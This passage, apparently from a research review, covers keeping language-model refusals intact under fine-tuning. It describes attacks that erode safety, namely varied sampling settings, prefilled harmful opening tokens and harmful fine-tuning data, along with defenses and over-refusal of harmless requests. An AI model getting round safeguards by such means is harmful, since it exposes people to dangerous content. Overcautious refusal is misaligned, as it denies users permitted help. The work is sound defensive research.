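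|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the automated judge could explain some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests at least once. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its errors probably don't explain most of the increase for Llama, unless it is much less accurate on Llama's refusals than on Olmo's.

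Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request word for word, but might by rewording it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Anyone who runs an open model can also choose the sampling settings. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that varying only those settings raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers to 54.9% on one benchmark and 84.3% on another.

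### Estimating failures too rare to see

A thousand refusals in a row are still statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and at that rate 100 attempts would produce at least one failure with probability 26%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that around a million samples are needed for a failure that happens once in 100,000 samples.

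Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They add a direction to the model's internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 0.01% under the original model and 20% under the unsafe one, with every harmful answer made more likely by the same factor. A batch of 500 samples would contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.0005, and dividing their total weight by 500 gives the original 0.01%. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

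The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes hides a recipe in a short story but the unsafe version nearly always writes a plain list, the samples will miss most of the real risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the samples contain many failures.

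Liu and colleagues use only the original model. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the partial answers. They then copy answers in promising groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. On a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about 0.00124%, the average estimate over 40 runs came within a few percent of the right value. But estimates from individual runs varied by more than the rate itself, so a single run could be badly wrong. The best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

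These methods estimate the risk for one prompt, while a deployed model receives millions of different ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that failures concentrate in particular regions of a set of test problems, and so samples more heavily there. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test set to a large deployment. If n queries have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

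1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

and a few dangerous queries often account for most of it. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p for the riskiest queries shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a failure probability of 0.0001%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.01%. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more falls of a third give 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries would fail about 1.7% of the time. A developer who sampled each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

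Forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for the probability of harmful answers in general.

### Why an average target is weak protection

Suppose fine-tuning leaves 99 refusals as likely as before and lowers the log-probability of a 100th by 5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.05 nats, but that one refusal is now 148 times less likely. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove more generally, in *Beyond Average Safety*, that if the average increase in loss is limited to μ, the loss on a share α of examples can still rise by more than τ whenever ατ is less than μ.

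They propose a chance constraint, which directly limits the share of safety examples that may lose more than τ nats compared with a reference model. Their main experiments set this share, α, to 5% and τ to 0.1 nats. The constraint alone doesn't limit how much worse those examples get, so five in every hundred refusals could disappear entirely.

A count changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. In training, Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a ramp,

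max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ)),

where Δ is the increase in an example's loss and β sets the slope. The ramp is at least 1 for every example past the threshold, so keeping its average below α guarantees that the share of such examples is below α too.

With their setting of β = 10, the expression 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) simplifies to 10Δ. Training therefore actually requires increases in loss to average no more than 0.005 nats, with decreases counted as zero. This still limits only the average, but the limit is very strict, and improvements on easy refusals can't offset increases in loss on hard ones. A single increase of 5 nats among 100 refusals exceeds the limit tenfold, although one among 1,000 would just pass.

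At each step, the training program checks whether the ordinary update would break the rule and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents it. It estimates compliance with the rule from only ten safety examples at a time. A problem that affects one refusal in a thousand would be absent from 99% of those batches.

Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on safe answers to create the references, then fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, for 20 epochs. The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. A classifier checked the answers to 700 new harmful prompts, and "Harm" is the percentage it flagged. SafeGrad, AsFT and SafeLoRA are earlier defenses that restrict how the weights can change.

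| Method | Film reviews: harm | Film reviews: accuracy | School math: harm | School math: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 35.0 | 94.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6 | 97.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 | 96.7 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| AsFT | 37.1 | 95.2 | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3 | 95.2 | 35.8 | 13.5 |
| Chance constraint | 34.0 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

On film reviews, the constraint kept harm at the reference level and reduced accuracy by less than two points. But on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, SafeLoRA had less harm than the constraint on all three tasks. It also had a lower 90th percentile of harm, although the constraint was meant to protect the tail.

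The exact tolerance seems to matter little. Varying α from 1% to 20% on film reviews left harm between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend. Entesari and Fazlyab don't compare their constraint with a limit on the plain average under the same algorithm, so they haven't measured the benefit of targeting the tail.

A limit set relative to a reference model also preserves that model's faults. The classifier flagged 55.3% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers as harmful, and 78.6% after the initial training on safe answers. The limit then kept the rate at about 78.6%.

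### Holding the first tokens in place

Averaging over tokens also hides failures, because a refusal depends heavily on how it starts. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they put "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of answers from the base model, which had no safety training, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, when they gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

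To protect these openings during later fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues scale the ordinary gradient at each position t with the same kind of multiplier as negative preference optimization,

2/(1 + e^(βₜd)),

where d is how many nats the training token's log-probability has risen above its value in the original model. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has risen by 3 nats, training continues at 0.5% of its normal strength if it is one of tokens two to five, 36% if it is the first, and 85% if it comes later. As in that method, there is no finite target.

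After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained one. On harmless school math data, the constrained loss lowered its accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, but a Gemma model lost no accuracy on the same data.

Two methods from 2026 select tokens by word rather than by position. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified the 50 tokens that a safety-trained Qwen model favored most, relative to its base version, when answering harmful questions. They include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. Raising the scores of all 50 in the base model cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions for these 50 tokens close to the reference model's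 and leaves the other tokens mostly unconstrained.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. "Harm" is the success rate of harmful prompts from HarmBench.

| Method | Math: accuracy | Math: harm | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: harm | News topics: accuracy | News topics: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 | 7.0 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
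| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Qi and colleagues' loss | 56.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 45.5 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 92.8 | 20.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

PACT lost little accuracy and prevented most of the damage, though harm still ended at two to four times its original level. The older loss did far worse than in the paper that introduced it, possibly because this experiment ran for 7,500 updates, and even a weakened push can add up over that many steps.

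Concentrating on 50 tokens explains only a small part of PACT's success. In a test on the news data, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left harm at 73.0%, and restricting it to the safety tokens lowered this only to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens brought it to 51.5%. Changing the reference produced the largest fall, to 10.5%. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model's context includes the start of that answer, which makes it less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues correct for this by mixing in predictions that the reference model makes without the user's prompt. A target probability taken from a reference model is useful only if that model would behave well in the same context.

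Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, penalize the squared difference between the fine-tuned and original models' raw scores for just three words, "I", "cannot" and "can't". This gives each score a finite target but doesn't fix the word's probability, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the score for "I" stays at 10 while the score for "Sure" rises from 6 to 12, the probability of choosing "I" over "Sure" falls from 98% to 12%.

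Even so, the method worked well in Bach and Tran's tests. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 highly harmful examples, adding the penalty during training reduced the rate of harmful responses from 62.3% to 0%. For a Llama 3 model, a penalty covering both "I" and "cannot" reduced the rate from 47.3% to 4.0%, below the 12.7% measured before fine-tuning. In a separate run on commonsense questions, the penalty raised accuracy from 66.8% to 67.8% at the smallest LoRA setting. But they used a weaker penalty for harmless data than for risky data, so these results don't establish that a single setting provides both the safety and the accuracy. Bach and Tran also caution that constraints on tokens may not be enough alone.

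An opening word can also mislead, since "I" begins both "I cannot" and "I can help". In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) filter training data using the score of "I" minus the score of "Sure" as a quick measure of safety. They found that the score of "Sure" rose even when the harmful training answers began with "I can help", so the measure is more reliable than the ambiguity of "I" suggests.

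Protecting only the opening leaves a model exposed if anything gets it past those first tokens. Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This training cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% when they supplied five harmful tokens, and cut the success rate of the attack that varied sampling settings from 54.9% to 11.3%. It offers some protection to a developer who wants to stop short of certainty on the first token, because a mistake there no longer decides the whole answer.

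### Safer, or only less trained?

Stopping training early gives a model less time to pick up harmful behavior, but also less time to learn its task. In Entesari and Fazlyab's math experiment, SafeLoRA and AsFT kept harm near the reference model's level, but accuracy ended below that model's 17%. The researchers rightly object that the resulting models look safe only because they failed to learn.

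The same objection applies, less strongly, to the chance constraint, which reached 26.7% accuracy against 63.3% for ordinary training. When only 5% of the math examples were harmful, the chance constraint had about three points less harm than SafeGrad (38.6% against 41.5%), but its accuracy was about 23 points lower (39.5% against 62.3%).

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, propose choosing each method's checkpoint by task accuracy before comparing safety. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data, with four LoRA settings each, and tested every epoch's checkpoint on 1,840 harmful prompts.

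The choice of checkpoint can change how a defense compares with ordinary training. For Llama-3.1-8B on school math, the most accurate checkpoint from ordinary LoRA training scored 68.5%, and 6.9% of its answers to the harmful prompts were judged harmful. SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint reduced harm to 2.5% but scored only 49.7%, a loss of 18.8 points. Its most accurate checkpoint kept most of the safety gain, with 3.2% harm, and scored 67.8%, a loss of only 0.7 points. On science questions, however, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint was both less accurate than ordinary training's (69.9% against 74.1%) and more harmful (6.7% against 3.6%).

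Safety generally worsened in the first one or two epochs and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. For both 8-billion-parameter models, harm ended near its original level. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why. With harmless data like theirs, a developer who stopped after one epoch to protect the model could have stopped when it was close to its least safe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a model can look unsafe because its answers no longer make sense. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge classified many of these answers as unsafe. For one Qwen model, measured harm rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. They recommend always checking that the answers are coherent.

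To test a target likelihood fairly, a researcher would save frequent checkpoints from an ordinary run and compare the model trained with the target to the checkpoint with the same task accuracy. If the two are equally harmful, the target only shortened training. If the checkpoint is more harmful, the target changed what the model learned. The researcher should choose checkpoints with one set of prompts and measure safety with another, using the same temperature as in deployment and enough samples to detect rare failures.

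The comparison also needs repeated runs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the LoRA settings but don't report repeating each setting with different seeds. On the math task, harm under the chance constraint varied by 5.2 points between seeds, so each method needs about eight runs for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors. Three runs would be too few, especially since the best stopping point can also move between runs, as the work on emergent misalignment found.

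### The cost of refusing too readily

Training a model to refuse harmful requests almost every time could also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Suppose a model refuses a request for poison 95% of the time and a question about how to kill a frozen computer program 1% of the time. Raising the refusal rate for the poison request to 99.9% multiplies the odds of refusal by about 53. If the odds of refusing the computer question rose by the same factor, the model would refuse it 35% of the time. If the log-odds rose by only half as much, it would refuse 7% of the time.

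Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests matters, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a model that refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 0.2% of the harmless ones answers 50 harmful requests and refuses about 2,000 harmless ones. If further training raises those rates to 99.9% and 1%, the model answers one harmful request and refuses about 10,000 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 49 prevented answers would have contained. It probably is if they would have given instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not if they would have been insults.

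No one seems to have measured yet how wrongful refusals change as refusals become more likely. The evaluations of safety tokens measured refusals of harmful prompts and accuracy on narrow tasks, and a model that had become too cautious in ordinary conversation could do well on both. Some indirect evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained a model to recover from harmful openings. Its win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, so it can't have been refusing many of them. But the training data also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and the test didn't focus on requests that only sound dangerous.

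XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the harmful prompts. Testing checkpoints on both sets as the refusal rate rises from 95% to 99.9% would measure the tradeoff directly.

If wrongful refusals did increase, lowering the target likelihood would reduce them but would also weaken refusals of harmful requests. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, paired with helpful answers, would address the cause, because the model could then lower the loss only by telling the two kinds of request apart.
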